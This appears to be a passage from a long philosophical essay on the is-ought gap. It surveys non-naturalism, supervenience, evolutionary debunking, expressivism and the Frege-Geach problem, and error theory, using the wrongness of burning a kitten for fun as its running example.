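Williamson's theory of properties also provides a way for P to fix W. Like Jackson, he holds that predicates stand for the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible world. Suppose that burning a kitten for fun is wrong in every possible world. Then "burns a kitten for fun" and "wrongly burns a kitten for fun" apply to the same agents in every world, so they stand for one property. They differ only in wording and in how people think, as with "furze" and "gorse", which a person could learn separately without realising that they name the same plant. Jackson needed supervenience to reach a similar result, while Williamson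 needs only the particular moral truth. He does not count this as a reduction of the moral to the natural, since we could equally well describe the shared property in moral words, and he stays neutral between naturalism and non-naturalism.

Williamson's theory also has the strange consequence that facts are the same if they hold in exactly the same possible worlds, so "Torturing for fun is wrong", if necessarily true, states the same fact as "7 is prime". Williamson accepts this and prefers his theory to more fine-grained rivals, which he thinks add a great deal of complexity and explain very little. On those rivals, wrongly burning a kitten differs from burning it because only the former involves wrongness. Someone who believes that wrongness is a further feature of the burning, which it has *because* of the pain and the amusement, will want a theory that can distinguish wrongly burning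 a kitten from burning it. And like Jackson's list of worlds, Williamson's identity doesn't help a reader of P who doesn't already know that burning a kitten for fun is wrong.

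## Whether moral facts are over and above natural facts

Non-naturalists think the gap between P and W is real, and that neither a definition nor a scientific discovery will close it. But they also think the man did wrong, so they conclude that there is a moral law, L, in addition to the physical facts and the kitten's pain. A simple version of L is the bridge principle that causing pain for fun is wrong. W follows from P, Q and L together.

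Naturalists can accept this argument too. They disagree with non-naturalists about what makes L true. If wrongness is a natural property, L identifies that property, or the acts that have it. Non-naturalists think L connects two different things, as a law of physics connects mass and force. In *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism*, Bhogal quotes an example from David Enoch. Enoch thinks we ought to give more to famine relief because people are starving and our money would help them, but also because of the principle that we ought to relieve suffering when we can.

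Enoch calls his view "robust" realism and accepts that it adds something to the world. Derek Parfit, whose *On What Matters* (2011) is the best-known recent defence of non-naturalism, held that irreducibly normative claims can be true in the strongest sense without implying that anything extra exists. Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, doubts that this "relaxed" version is coherent, because it rejects the parts of expressivism that explain how there could be truth without extra entities. The difference matters little for the kitten, because on either version someone who believed all of P and Q but denied W would be missing a truth.

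### The case for a further fact

Parfit thought that if there were no irreducible moral facts, nothing would matter. He wrote that normativity "is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts". Hayward connects this to the worry that someone who knew which properties "wrong" stood for on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth could still wonder which community had the right concept. Studying how each community uses its words wouldn't tell her. Non-naturalists conclude that there must be a deeper fact about which natural facts matter. Naturalists can reply that "right" is also a word in our language, and that whatever gives it its meaning also settles which concept is right. But then each community may again be correct by its own standard.

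Enoch's main argument answers Harman's demand that moral facts should explain something. According to the philosopher Alex Worsnip, it draws an analogy between explaining and deliberating. It goes roughly like this:

1. We are justified in believing in electrons because they are indispensable for explaining what we observe.
2. We can no more give up deliberating about what to do than we can give up explaining.
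3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable for deliberating.
4. So we are justified in believing in irreducibly normative truths.

Line 3 is about what deliberation is like. Suppose a neighbour sees the man buying lighter fluid, hears him joke about the kitten and wonders whether to call the police. Unlike someone choosing between two identical tins of soup, she thinks one answer may be better than the other and that she could get it wrong. So she seems to be looking for an answer that her choice won't create.

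The analogy with electrons is open to doubt. A traveller lost in the desert needs water, but that is no evidence that there is any nearby. Enoch challenges critics to explain why being indispensable for explanation should be any better as evidence. There is no guarantee that good explanations exist either, so perhaps we trust our best explanations only because we can't stop trying to explain things.

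Joe Carlsmith objects to line 3. He imagines learning for certain that there are no non-natural facts and then coming across a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. He thinks he and a friend would see its fear and pain and set it free, without feeling that the question of what to do had stopped making sense. The neighbour could likewise deliberate about the kitten's pain and the risk of being wrong about the man's plans. She needs to care about the kitten, but it isn't obvious that she needs to believe in irreducibly normative truths.

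Many non-naturalists also object to naturalism more directly. Enoch writes that normative facts are "just too different" from natural facts to be a kind of natural fact. Parfit thought that naturalism could not be true, just as it could not be true that rivers are sonnets or that heat is a shade of blue. *Resisting Reductive Realism* (Laskowski 2020) illustrates the objection by comparing the claim that for an action to be good is for it to maximise pleasure with the claim that for a liquid to be alcohol is for it to consist of a certain compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. The claim about alcohol may be false, but many people feel that the claim about goodness isn't even a candidate for truth.

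Laskowski is sympathetic to naturalism but has this feeling too, and tries to explain it. Mark Schroeder had suggested that philosophers find reductions of the moral to the natural incredible because nobody has yet proposed a good one. But Enoch suggests that people who share his intuition would be entitled to reject even reductions that nobody has thought of yet, so the feeling seems to come before the arguments. Laskowski traces it to how the concept of wrongness works:

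1. Part of thinking that an act is wrong is applying a simple concept of a natural property, which Laskowski calls "gnorw".
2. The other part is an active desire to avoid acts that are gnorw.
3. A scientific description of the same property does not arouse this desire.
4. So the property seems different when we think of it as wrongness, even though it is the same property.

If this is correct, people would feel that wrongness was too different from anything natural even if it were natural. The feeling would then be poor evidence that wrongness isn't natural, though explaining it away doesn't show that wrongness is natural. The account also implies that everyone who understands "wrong" shares a certain desire. Laskowski accepts this, suggesting that people who understand the word at least want to get along with others in their society. The man with the matches is a difficulty for this view,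 because he might sincerely agree that burning the kitten was wrong and say he had never cared whether he did wrong.

### Why the law holds in every possible world

People say that burning the kitten was wrong because it was cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* reports that in 1977 J. L. Mackie asked what relation this "because" stands for, if the meanings of the words do not make cruelty entail wrongness, and how anyone finds out that the relation holds. The entry points out that these questions are not yet an objection, since a realist may be able to answer them.

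A non-naturalist can say that L connects cruelty with wrongness. But if L is a fact of its own, it seems L could have been false while the fire, the pain and the amusement stayed the same. Most non-naturalists accept supervenience, so they need to explain why L can't vary independently of the natural facts.

Simon Blackburn, a British expressivist, turned this difficulty into an argument against realism. He relied on a distinction between weak and strong supervenience. According to weak supervenience, two acts in the *same* world can't be alike in every other way and differ morally. Strong supervenience says this about acts in different worlds as well. Weak supervenience therefore allows one world in which utilitarianism is true and another in which Kant's theory is true, as long as each theory holds throughout its own world. Blackburn's argument is roughly this:

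1. Anyone who understands moral words knows that two exactly similar burnings in one world can't differ in whether they are wrong.
2. But understanding moral words does not tell us which acts are wrong. So as far as meaning goes, burning a kitten for fun could be wrong in one world and innocent in another that is otherwise the same.
3. Meaning therefore allows both worlds but rules out a mixed world, where one burning is wrong and another exactly like it is not.
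4. Realists cannot explain why it rules out mixed worlds.

Blackburn thought expressivists could explain supervenience. If the purpose of moral talk is to guide our choices by the other features of acts, then condemning one burning while excusing an exact copy would defeat that purpose. Jackson, who used supervenience to argue that moral properties are descriptive, would reject line 2.

Non-naturalists usually accept line 2 and have to deal with line 4. One reply in *Supervenience and moral realism* (1994) is that supervenience doesn't need an explanation. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick similarly wrote that we have to accept an arbitrary element in physical facts but cannot "admit a similar unexplained variation" in right and wrong. But this reply only restates how firmly we believe in supervenience, whereas Blackburn wanted to know what makes it true.

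Non-naturalists can do better by appealing to L's status as a law. Bhogal observes that it is natural to think moral principles, like the laws of physics, apply always and everywhere and don't mention particular individuals. So whether L or some other general law holds in a world, that law covers both burnings. There is no mixed world because no moral law picks out one kitten by name. This explains weak supervenience, but it doesn't explain why another law couldn't have held instead of L.

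Many non-naturalists say that L is metaphysically necessary, meaning true in every possible world. This gives them strong supervenience, but it comes close to asserting what they need to explain. David Lewis made a similar complaint about David Armstrong's theory that a physical law is a relation of "necessitation" between properties. Lewis replied that giving a relation this name doesn't make it necessitate anything. If wrongness is as separate from cruelty as non-naturalists say, calling the link between them necessary doesn't explain why an act can't be cruel without being wrong.

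Kit Fine holds that L is necessary only in a moral sense. In a passage that *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism* quotes, he distinguishes three sources of necessity: "the identity of things, the natural order, and the normative order". Having atoms with 79 protons is part of the identity of gold. The natural order makes it impossible to travel faster than light, and the normative order makes it impossible for cruelty to be innocent. Fine denies that any of these kinds of necessity reduces to the others.

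Gideon Rosen builds on this in *What is normative necessity* (2020), arguing roughly as follows:

1. A truth is metaphysically necessary only if it holds because of what things are.
2. If non-naturalism is true, nothing about what pain, fun or wrongness *is* makes it wrong to cause pain for fun.
3. So if non-naturalism is true, L is not metaphysically necessary.

Rosen calls a truth normatively necessary if it would have held however the non-normative facts had turned out. L is necessary in this sense, because causing pain for fun would still have been wrong if the kitten had been a puppy, the man had been lonelier, or the whole town had cheered. This is probably all the necessity we need for ordinary moral thinking. But if L is necessary only in this sense, there is a metaphysically possible world in which P and Q are true and W is false, so Rosen has to give up supervenience in its strong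 metaphysical form. The first half of claim 4 in the kitten argument would then be true in all three senses of "follows".

Laskowski struggles to conceive of a world that is naturally just like ours but where slavery was not wrong. Rosen, however, told Laskowski in correspondence that he can easily conceive of failures of supervenience. Hattiangadi and Hills had blamed the difficulty on moral disgust. Laskowski doubts this because it is also hard to imagine a world otherwise like ours where everyone with dark hair is obliged to turn a cartwheel on the third Sunday of each month, and cartwheels are not disgusting.

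If L could have been false, it would be like the laws of physics, which most philosophers think could have been different. They think the world could have been Newtonian even if quantum field theory is true. Bhogal asks why most of them treat moral laws differently. With both kinds of law, particular facts could easily have been different while the laws stayed the same. If Margot had punched Kosta in a professional wrestling match, the punch might have been acceptable, and if Hewan had thrown the ball more gently, it might not have broken the window.

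Some philosophers of science think that physical laws are necessary, partly because massive objects seem to attract one another because of their mass, without any separate law. If attracting other things is part of what mass is, then mass could not have behaved differently. Bhogal thinks the same idea is more convincing in ethics. Suppose someone sees that an act will kill many people and save no one, but says she can't understand why it is wrong until she learns that a special relation holds between killing and wrongness. Her moral thinking has gone wrong, because the deaths should have been enough to explain it. In physics the idea depends on a disputed principle about which things can have necessary connections, whereas in ethics it depends on judgements about how a good person thinks. Bhogal therefore suggests that killing is wrong because of what killing and wrongness are, which would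 make the law connecting them necessary.

This would explain why L couldn't have been false. But if the kitten's pain and the man's amusement are enough to make the burning wrong, L is no longer a separate fact that helps explain the wrongness, and the view starts to look like naturalism. Bhogal sees this problem and suggests that natural facts may explain moral facts in a special, moral way, even though moral facts are something more than natural ones. Non-naturalists need to say what this special kind of explanation is. Naturalists don't have this problem, because if wrongness is nothing beyond certain natural facts, it must be present whenever they are. Fine and Rosen avoid it too, but they have to accept a possible world in which the man burns the kitten and does nothing wrong.

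### How anyone could know the law

Mackie's other question was how we find out that cruelty is wrong. Parfit and most other non-naturalists think that moral properties don't cause anything, so on their view the wrongness of burning Harman's cat doesn't help cause the onlooker to condemn it. Enoch accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) that realists need to explain how we have access to moral truths.

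Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes the problem harder by asking where moral beliefs come from. Across cultures, people tend to believe that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Natural selection would favour creatures with these tendencies, while creatures that took danger as a reason to approach would soon die out. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies rather than moral principles, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that culture and reflection then shaped these tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's babies. Pity for a burning kitten may have a similar history, perhaps as a by-product of caring for infants.

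Street then offers realists a choice. They can say that these evolutionary pressures have nothing to do with moral truth. In that case, our moral beliefs could be true only by luck, like a boat that reaches Bermuda by drifting on the wind and tides. Reflection can't correct them, because we can test moral beliefs only against other moral beliefs, which come from the same source.

Realists can also say that evolution selected for people who grasped moral truths, as it selected for fast cheetahs. Parfit suggested something like this. Street treats this claim as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. Believing that we should return favours helped our ancestors because it got them to return favours, much as a reflex helps by pulling a hand away from a hot surface. This explains why the belief spread, whether or not it is true, so the explanation doesn't need moral truths.

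Carlsmith makes a related point with a robot, Rosie, whose only goal is to maximise whatever is written in a certain envelope. She lives in a computer simulation, and the unopened envelope is outside it, on her maker's desk. She has strong intuitions in favour of producing helium. Then her maker tells her that he chose her intuitions by asking Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie, and that Merkel answered helium. Carlsmith thinks Rosie should now admit that she has no idea what is in the envelope, and that thinking harder would only make her views about helium more consistent.

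It wouldn't help if the contents of the envelope were necessary. The billionth digit of pi couldn't have been different, but if Rosie felt it was 9 only because 9 reminded Merkel of apple pie, her feeling would be worthless as evidence. So even if non-naturalists could show that L is metaphysically necessary, they would still have to explain how they know it. Carlsmith thinks non-naturalists are in Rosie's position. On their view, L influenced neither evolution nor their upbringing, so it doesn't matter which of these their moral beliefs come from.

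The best reply to Street's dilemma draws partly on Enoch's suggestion that moral beliefs and moral facts can match because of some third factor, even if neither influences the other. Evolution pushed people towards valuing survival, and survival is at least somewhat good, so evolution pushed people in roughly the right direction, and reflection can improve on their starting point. This argument assumes a moral truth, that survival is good, to defend our knowledge of moral truths. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, supposes first that a certain normative claim is true and then that it is false, and concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to realists' worries in either case.

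The other idea is that this kind of circle is unavoidable. We can't check that our eyes are reliable without looking at things, and we can't defend reasoning without using it. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common version of this reply, on which Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for *belief*. It is much stranger to say that our attitudes determine what we have reason to believe than to say that they determine what we have reason to do. Street's own argument relies on there being good reasons to believe in natural selection.

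I think that relying on a moral belief doesn't by itself disqualify Enoch's reply, but that moral beliefs are still worse off than eyesight. If we trust our eyes, we can find out how light reaches them and why animals with accurate vision did better, which explains why our eyes are reliable. But if Rosie trusts her intuitions, she finds out only that she was extraordinarily lucky. Enoch admits that his view leaves some luck, since evolution happened to favor something good, but he thinks this much is acceptable. Being right about W seems to take more luck than being right that survival is good. Human survival being good doesn't show that a kitten's pain is bad, and the pressures that made our ancestors care for their children may also have made them indifferent to outsiders.

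Non-naturalists often compare ethics with mathematics. Numbers, like moral facts, don't seem to cause anything, but people know there is no largest prime. Carlsmith points out that we would expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about prime numbers, and asks whether we should expect them to agree about right and wrong. If non-naturalists say yes, because minds can somehow respond to moral truths, they are making a prediction about minds that could be false. Carlsmith thinks this is their best option, even though it gives moral facts some influence over what happens in the natural world. If they say no, it is hard to see why we should think that our moral beliefs, rather than the aliens', happen to be true.

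### Hayward's moral objection

If non-natural facts cause nothing, a world without them would look and feel exactly like ours, and the kitten would scream just as loudly. Hayward argues that this makes it immoral to believe in non-naturalism, because non-naturalists are committed to saying:

- If there are no non-natural facts, it was not wrong to set the kitten on fire.

Hayward's example is a partner in distress. We often judge people by what would make them give up their commitments. It is reasonable to think you would owe your partner less if she had been cheating on you for five years, but brutish to think so if she had put on weight. Hayward compares non-naturalists with a baseball fan who seriously believes that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight, and with Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks everything is permitted if God is dead. If you stopped caring about your partner's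 pain because you had become a naturalist, that would be just as much of a betrayal, since nothing about her or her pain would have changed.

Non-naturalists can answer that the kitten's pain itself gives the man a reason to stop, and that the only non-natural fact is that the pain *is* a reason. Hayward accepts this but replies that the problem remains, because non-naturalists would still take a discovery in metaphysics as grounds for no longer counting the pain as a reason.

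Non-naturalists can also answer that W simply is a non-natural truth, so Hayward's conditional is no worse than "if the burning wasn't wrong, it wasn't wrong". Hayward thinks this begs the question, and borrows Shamik Dasgupta's point that you can't call a feature of the world "goodness" until you have shown that we should promote it, just as you can't call mercury "water" when it is silvery and boils at 357°C. Bhogal thinks the non-naturalists' answer may work for wrongness itself but works less well for L. If L consists in a special relation between cruelty and wrongness, whether the burning was wrong depends on that relation as well as on the cruelty, and the relation is not wrongness itself.

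Another reply is that non-natural moral facts exist necessarily, so the "if" part of the conditional could never be true. But Hayward thinks we can judge people by their attitudes to impossible situations. Someone who would torture Doctor Who is wicked, even if the Doctor's kind of time travel is logically impossible. More importantly, non-naturalists might change their minds, as many theists have, and they should plan for that. Hayward thinks it would be wrong to plan on becoming nihilists.

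Probably few of them would. David Lewis suggested that people who learned there were no non-natural facts might settle for naturalism or expressivism as second best. Hayward replies that non-naturalism gives them no moral grounds for doing this, and that if second best is good enough, there was little reason to believe in non-natural facts in the first place.

Hayward claims to have shown only that morality shouldn't depend on non-natural facts, not that there are none. A non-naturalist who is certain of W can also use the conditional to argue that since the man did wrong, there must be non-natural facts. That argument is valid, but it relies on Parfit's claim that nothing else could make W true. Anyone who would still believe W after learning that there were no non-natural facts has already rejected that claim.

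## Whether "wrong" states a fact at all

Naturalists and non-naturalists agree that W states a fact, but disagree about whether that fact is anything beyond P and Q. Expressivists and error theorists think there is no such fact, so the wrongness of burning the kitten is not a fact missing from P. Expressivists think people who assert W aren't trying to describe anything, while error theorists think those people are trying to describe something that doesn't exist.

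### Wrongness as a plan for feelings

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare argued that moral sentences belong to the same broad family as imperatives. No description of a room, however detailed, entails the command "shut the door", because a command does not describe anything. If calling an act wrong is also a way of prescribing, we should expect Hume's law to hold.

Hare focused on what people do when they speak. In *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, Schroeder (2008) explains that later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, give the meaning of a sentence by saying what it is to *think* it. To think that grass is green is to have a belief about grass. To think W is to have some other attitude towards the burning, and expressivists have to say what that attitude is.

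Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, starts with someone who feels a flash of resentment because a friend has taken the slice of cake she wanted. The resentment subsides when she reflects that the friend had as much right to it as she did. Gibbard suggests that her judgement works much like a plan not to resent this sort of thing. People can't choose their feelings as they choose their actions, but their feelings respond somewhat to such judgements. On his account, to think that an act is morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in everyone else. So a person who thinks W plans, in effect, to resent people who burn kittens for fun, and to feel guilty if she does it herself.

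A biologist could explain why a social species with language came to control its resentment by talking things over, and could record that the onlookers judged the burning wrong. Gibbard points out that this account would contain no fact about whether they judged correctly. The onlookers were asking how to feel about the man, and a report of how people do feel doesn't answer that. Expressivists can therefore agree with Wittgenstein that the book of facts contains no ethics, without agreeing that ethics is nonsense. Gibbard also accepts Moore's conclusion that no natural science contains an "ought", but sees no need for non-natural properties. Mackie doubted that anything in the fabric of the universe could have "to-be-doneness" built into it. Gibbard replies that thinking an act is to be done amounts to deciding to do it, so the universe doesn't need to contain such a thing.

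Gibbard considers an objection about ties. Suppose a neighbour could put out the fire equally well with a bucket of water or a wet blanket. She thinks either would be okay, but she will use only one, so her thought that the other is okay can't be a plan to use it. A critic may conclude that being okay is a real property, and that we must explain planning in terms of it. Gibbard answers that the neighbour forms preferences before she picks. Thinking the blanket okay means ruling out preferring anything else to it, and this too is an attitude.

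Expressivism does not make W a claim about the speaker's feelings. An expressivist can agree with Yudkowsky that burning kittens would still be wrong if a drug made everyone enjoy it, because she can plan now to blame anyone who burns kittens in that situation, including herself.

Expressivism isn't needed to explain why W does not follow *logically* from P. As Pigden showed, no substantive conclusion about hedgehogs follows logically from premises that don't mention hedgehogs either. Expressivism's advantage is in explaining why W might not follow a priori. If Gibbard is right, a reader of P and Q who understands "wrong" knows what kind of question she faces but still has to make up her mind.

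### If burning kittens is wrong

In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle, the same Searle who derived an "ought" from a promise, independently raised what philosophers now call the Frege-Geach problem. It concerns arguments like this one:

1. Burning kittens is wrong.
2. If burning kittens is wrong, paying someone to do it is wrong.
3. So paying someone to burn kittens is wrong.

Suppose that "burning kittens is wrong" gets its meaning from expressing disapproval of burning kittens. Someone who asserts line 1 disapproves of it. But someone who asserts line 2 may be undecided about burning kittens and think only that paying someone to do it is no better than doing it oneself. The words "burning kittens is wrong" don't express disapproval in line 2, so they would mean different things in the two lines. The argument would then be like a bad inference that Woods (2017) gives as an example in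 *The Frege-Geach Problem*: Barclays is a bank, banks are the shores of bodies of water, so Barclays is the shore of a body of water. But the argument about kittens is plainly valid.

Hare replied in 1970 that everyone has to explain how complex sentences get their meaning. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "this is green", but "green" means the same in both, because "not" turns the truth conditions of the second sentence into those of the first. Perhaps "if" and "not" change speech acts or attitudes in a similar way. That would let "wrong" keep one meaning, but Hare still had to say what "if" and "not" do. Schroeder points out that a rule turning every speech act into a promise to get married before July would also fit Hare's description, but would be useless as an account of "not".

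Some philosophers hoped to avoid this work by arguing that "it is true that burning kittens is wrong" may mean no more than "burning kittens is wrong". Expressivists can call W true in this minimal sense, and perhaps that is enough for valid arguments. Jamie Dreier answered by inventing the word "hiyo" and supposing that people shout "Bob is hiyo" to greet Bob. We can add that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, but this doesn't help anyone understand "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton".

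Blackburn at first took line 2 to express disapproval of the combination of disapproving of burning kittens and not disapproving of paying for it. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 then has the combination of attitudes she disapproves of. Mark van Roojen objected in 1996 that we could replace line 2 with "It is wrong to disapprove of burning kittens and not disapprove of paying someone to do it". On Blackburn's account this expresses the same attitude as line 2, so the new argument should be valid too. But it isn't, because it could be wrong to have that combination of attitudes even if paying isn't wrong. Blackburn had found a real conflict, but it resembles the conflict in a man who thinks murder is wrong and murders anyway, rather than a contradiction.

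Gibbard's solution uses complete plans. As Woods explains it, we imagine pairs, each made up of a complete set of facts and a plan for what to do and feel in every situation. A sentence allows some of these pairs and rules out others. If we leave the facts aside for a moment, there are four kinds of plan to consider:

| Whom the plan blames | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who burn kittens and people who pay for it | allows | allows | allows |
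| Only people who burn them | allows | rules out | rules out |
| Only people who pay | rules out | allows | allows |
| Neither | rules out | allows | rules out |

Only the plan in the first row is consistent with lines 1 and 2, and it is also consistent with line 3. Someone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third has therefore ruled out every complete plan. In all three lines, "wrong" sorts plans by who is blamed under them. Van Roojen's argument is not valid on this account, because a plan could include blaming people for having a certain combination of attitudes without blaming anyone who pays.

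Putting the facts back in makes the is-ought gap precise. "If the kitten is in pain, burning it is wrong" rules out every pair in which the kitten is in pain and the plan doesn't blame the person who burns it. A reader who learns P and Q can discard every pair whose facts don't match, but some of the remaining plans blame the man and others don't. She can't conclude W until she adds a bridge principle, such as "causing pain for fun is wrong", which rules out the pairs whose plans don't blame him. This result assumes that any plan can be combined with any set of facts. Analytic naturalists will reject that assumption, as they will the freedom assumed by the models that prove Hume's law.

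Gibbard's method also assumes that plans can be inconsistent in the way beliefs can. *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, by the philosophers Schroeter and Schroeter, illustrates this with courtship. Someone who decides to court a woman is committed to not intending anything inconsistent with courting her. This is plausible, but the word "not" causes trouble. Nicholas Unwin noticed that it can go in three places:

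- Jon doesn't think that burning kittens is wrong.
- Jon thinks that burning kittens is not wrong.
- Jon thinks that not burning kittens is wrong.

If thinking that burning kittens is wrong is just disapproving of it, "not" can go in only two places. Jon may not disapprove of burning kittens, or he may disapprove of not burning them. Neither describes Jon if he has considered the matter and finds nothing wrong with it. Gibbard's account of "wrong" can describe this attitude as planning *not to blame* people who burn kittens, whereas someone who merely fails to disapprove may have no plan at all. But as Woods notes, the same problem arises for Gibbard's more basic notion of what one ought to do, because thinking that one ought to do something is just planning to do it. Gibbard then needs a further state, such as ruling out a preference, that conflicts with planning in the way two contradictory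 beliefs conflict.

Schroeder complains that expressivists take for granted the clash between thinking something wrong and thinking it not wrong, when that is what they have to explain. Gibbard replies that everyone has to make a similar assumption somewhere, and Woods agrees that nobody has a compelling explanation of why contradictory beliefs clash. But for ordinary sentences, we need to make that assumption only about belief. Expressivists seem to need a new attitude for "not wrong", another for "wrong and wrong", and others for "was wrong" and "possibly wrong". Schroeder thinks Horgan and Timmons's version of expressivism quickly commits them to thousands of attitudes.

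In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder tries to build a better version of expressivism with a single attitude. On this view, to think W is to be *for* blaming the man for the burning. To handle sentences that mix moral and factual claims, Schroeder had to treat even "grass is green" as expressing an attitude, being for proceeding as if grass is green, and the system still had trouble with tenses and with words like "possibly". Woods thinks expressivists don't need a single attitude. Approving of something clearly clashes with disapproving of it, even though these are two attitudes.

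Hybrid theories make the problem much easier by adding a belief. On one version, W expresses both the belief that the burning has some descriptive property G and disapproval of whatever has G. In a conditional, W contributes only the content of the belief, and the sentence as a whole expresses the disapproval. But the factual part of W may then follow from P and Q, as it does if G is causing pain for fun. In that case, the only gap would be between knowing that the man caused pain for fun and disapproving of it.

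So the Frege-Geach problem has not refuted expressivism, and Gibbard's method handles the argument about paying someone to burn kittens. But the problem does show how much theory expressivists need to explain such arguments. "Wrong" behaves just as "grey" does in every kind of sentence, and the simplest explanation is that both words describe things. Error theorists accept this explanation.

### What error theorists think is missing

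J. L. Mackie defended error theory in *Ethics* (1977). Dines (2023), in *Ethics Without Errors*, describes a two-step method for constructing such theories from Richard Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* (2001). The theorist identifies a requirement essential to a word's meaning, then shows that nothing in the world meets it.

Joyce's example is *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness that some Polynesian cultures recognise. A thing that is tapu is unclean in a way that passes to people by contact, spreads from them like a contagion, and disappears after certain rituals, usually washing. Nothing has this combination of features, so nothing is tapu. For "wrong", the argument goes roughly like this:

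1. If it was wrong for the man to burn the kitten, he had a reason not to do it, whatever he wanted and whatever institutions he belonged to.
2. Nobody has a reason of that kind.
3. So it was not wrong for the man to burn the kitten.

Line 1 concerns the meaning of "wrong". It treats moral demands as categorical in Kant's sense, so that even the man who lives alone, will never be caught and feels no remorse has a reason to put the matches away. Whether the world contains such demands is the subject of Line 2. Mackie thought that a demand with this authority would be unlike anything else we know of. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Jonas Olson similarly finds it strange that a fact could simply count in favour of an action, for anyone.

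Philippa Foot denied line 1 in 1972, when she held that the man's act was wrong even if he had no reason to refrain. Whether "wrong" can be used this way depends on which assumptions behind the word we can give up without turning it into a different word. People once thought moving meant changing position in absolute space. There is no absolute space, but we still talk about motion, because the word was for keeping track of changes of position. People also once thought some women had magical powers. When they found out that nobody does, they concluded that there were no witches, because having magical powers was what made someone a witch. Joyce thinks "wrong" is like "witch", while Foot's early view makes it more like "motion".

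Joyce's test is whether a word would still serve its purpose without the mistaken belief. But people use "wrong" for several purposes. If its purpose is to tell a determined kitten-burner that he has a reason to stop, Foot's version is useless. If its purpose is to identify acts that the rest of us should prevent, condemn and teach children not to do, Foot's version would serve almost as well as the original. Dines rejects error theory, the view that all moral claims are mistaken, and thinks ethical thought is practically indispensable. He suggests that many arguments for error theory support a more local version, such as a utilitarian's view that there are no moral rights.

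Many people respond to line 3 by rejecting the argument for it. This reply is often called Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who claimed he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to deny it. We are surely more certain of W than of a claim about what kinds of reasons there could be. So if W and line 2 conflict, we should give up line 2 or find the mistake in line 1.

Christopher Cowie, in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, calls this the fundamental challenge for error theorists and surveys their answers, using the Holocaust as the example. Olson argues that we can explain why moral convictions seem so certain without supposing that they are true. Cowie says he has never met anyone who found error theory incredible for this reason and changed their mind after learning where the conviction came from. Other error theorists recommend that we go on making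 moral judgements in everyday life. But W is still untrue on their view, and someone who condemns the man in everyday life while denying in philosophical discussion that he did wrong may have trouble keeping the two attitudes separate.

Error theorists deny both that burning the kitten is wrong and that it is permissible. Some critics think this is incoherent, because an act that is not impermissible is by definition permissible. Cowie follows Bart Streumer and Daniel Wodak in comparing permissibility with spiritual purity. If everything that is not spiritually pure were automatically spiritually impure, nobody could reject the whole idea of spiritual purity, yet rejecting it is reasonable.

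Cowie himself defends error theory by arguing that everybody has to accept some unwelcome moral conclusions. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a man in front of it to save the five. Frances Kamm's best-known principle for distinguishing such cases depends, roughly, on whether a death is a causal means to saving the others or a non-causal "flip side" of saving them. Shelly Kagan objected that this difference does not seem morally important. So we have to give up either some verdicts about trolleys or our sense of what matters. Cowie thinks there are many such puzzles, and that only error theorists can escape them, because they accept no moral claims. He allows that error theory may have somewhat worse consequences than its rivals, but argues that it makes up for this by being simpler in other ways.

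This doesn't do much to weaken W. The trolley puzzles show that some of our moral convictions must be false, which is a reason to be less sure of the ones that conflict. But no such puzzle makes anyone choose between W and another conviction they hold as firmly. Still, the certainty of W doesn't show which premise of the error theorist's argument is false. A person can be completely sure that the man did wrong and quite unsure whether he had a reason to stop that didn't depend on what he wanted. W is therefore good evidence against error theory but not evidence for non-naturalism.

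### Knowing every moral fact

Clarke-Doane argues that even if error theorists are mistaken and "wrong" states a fact, someone who knew all the moral facts would still not have settled what to do. This "new open question" grew out of Moral Twin Earth, but it is about action, not the meaning of words.

It needs a rival to what we ought to do. Imagine a property that is like it except that animals count for nothing, and call it what we *ought-twin* to do. The man ought not to burn the kitten. But burning it will amuse him and no human being will mind, so let us say that he ought-twin to burn it. Then the argument goes like this:

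1. The man knows that he ought not to burn the kitten.
2. He also knows that he ought-twin to burn it.
3. Knowing both, he can still ask whether to do what he ought or what he ought-twin to do.
4. So knowing what he ought to do does not settle what to do.

Telling him that he ought to act on what he ought to do doesn't help, because it is equally true that he ought-twin to act on what he ought-twin to do. Consulting an expert on language wouldn't help either. Even if everyone in the universe used "ought" for the same property, he would learn only which property the word stands for. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane presents the argument as a radical version of Moore's, on which someone could know that a thing was good and still ask what to do about it.

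The argument therefore applies to non-naturalists as much as to naturalists. In his comments on Williamson, Clarke-Doane calls realism about moral facts "cheap" and considers four replies Williamson might make.

Williamson could say that knowing what you ought to do doesn't guarantee that you will want to do it. Clarke-Doane agrees, but his question is about deciding what to do, not about motivation. A weak-willed man may still feel drawn to the matches after deciding to leave the kitten alone, whereas the man in the argument hasn't yet decided.

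Another reply is that real oughts mark a deeper division in nature than ought-twins do. If this naturalness has nothing to do with value, it is irrelevant, as in Eklund's example of the community whose favourite foods happen to share a chemical element. If it does have to do with value, it has a twin as well. What we ought to do has the kind of naturalness that matters, what we ought-twin to do has the kind that matters-twin, and the man can ask which to follow.

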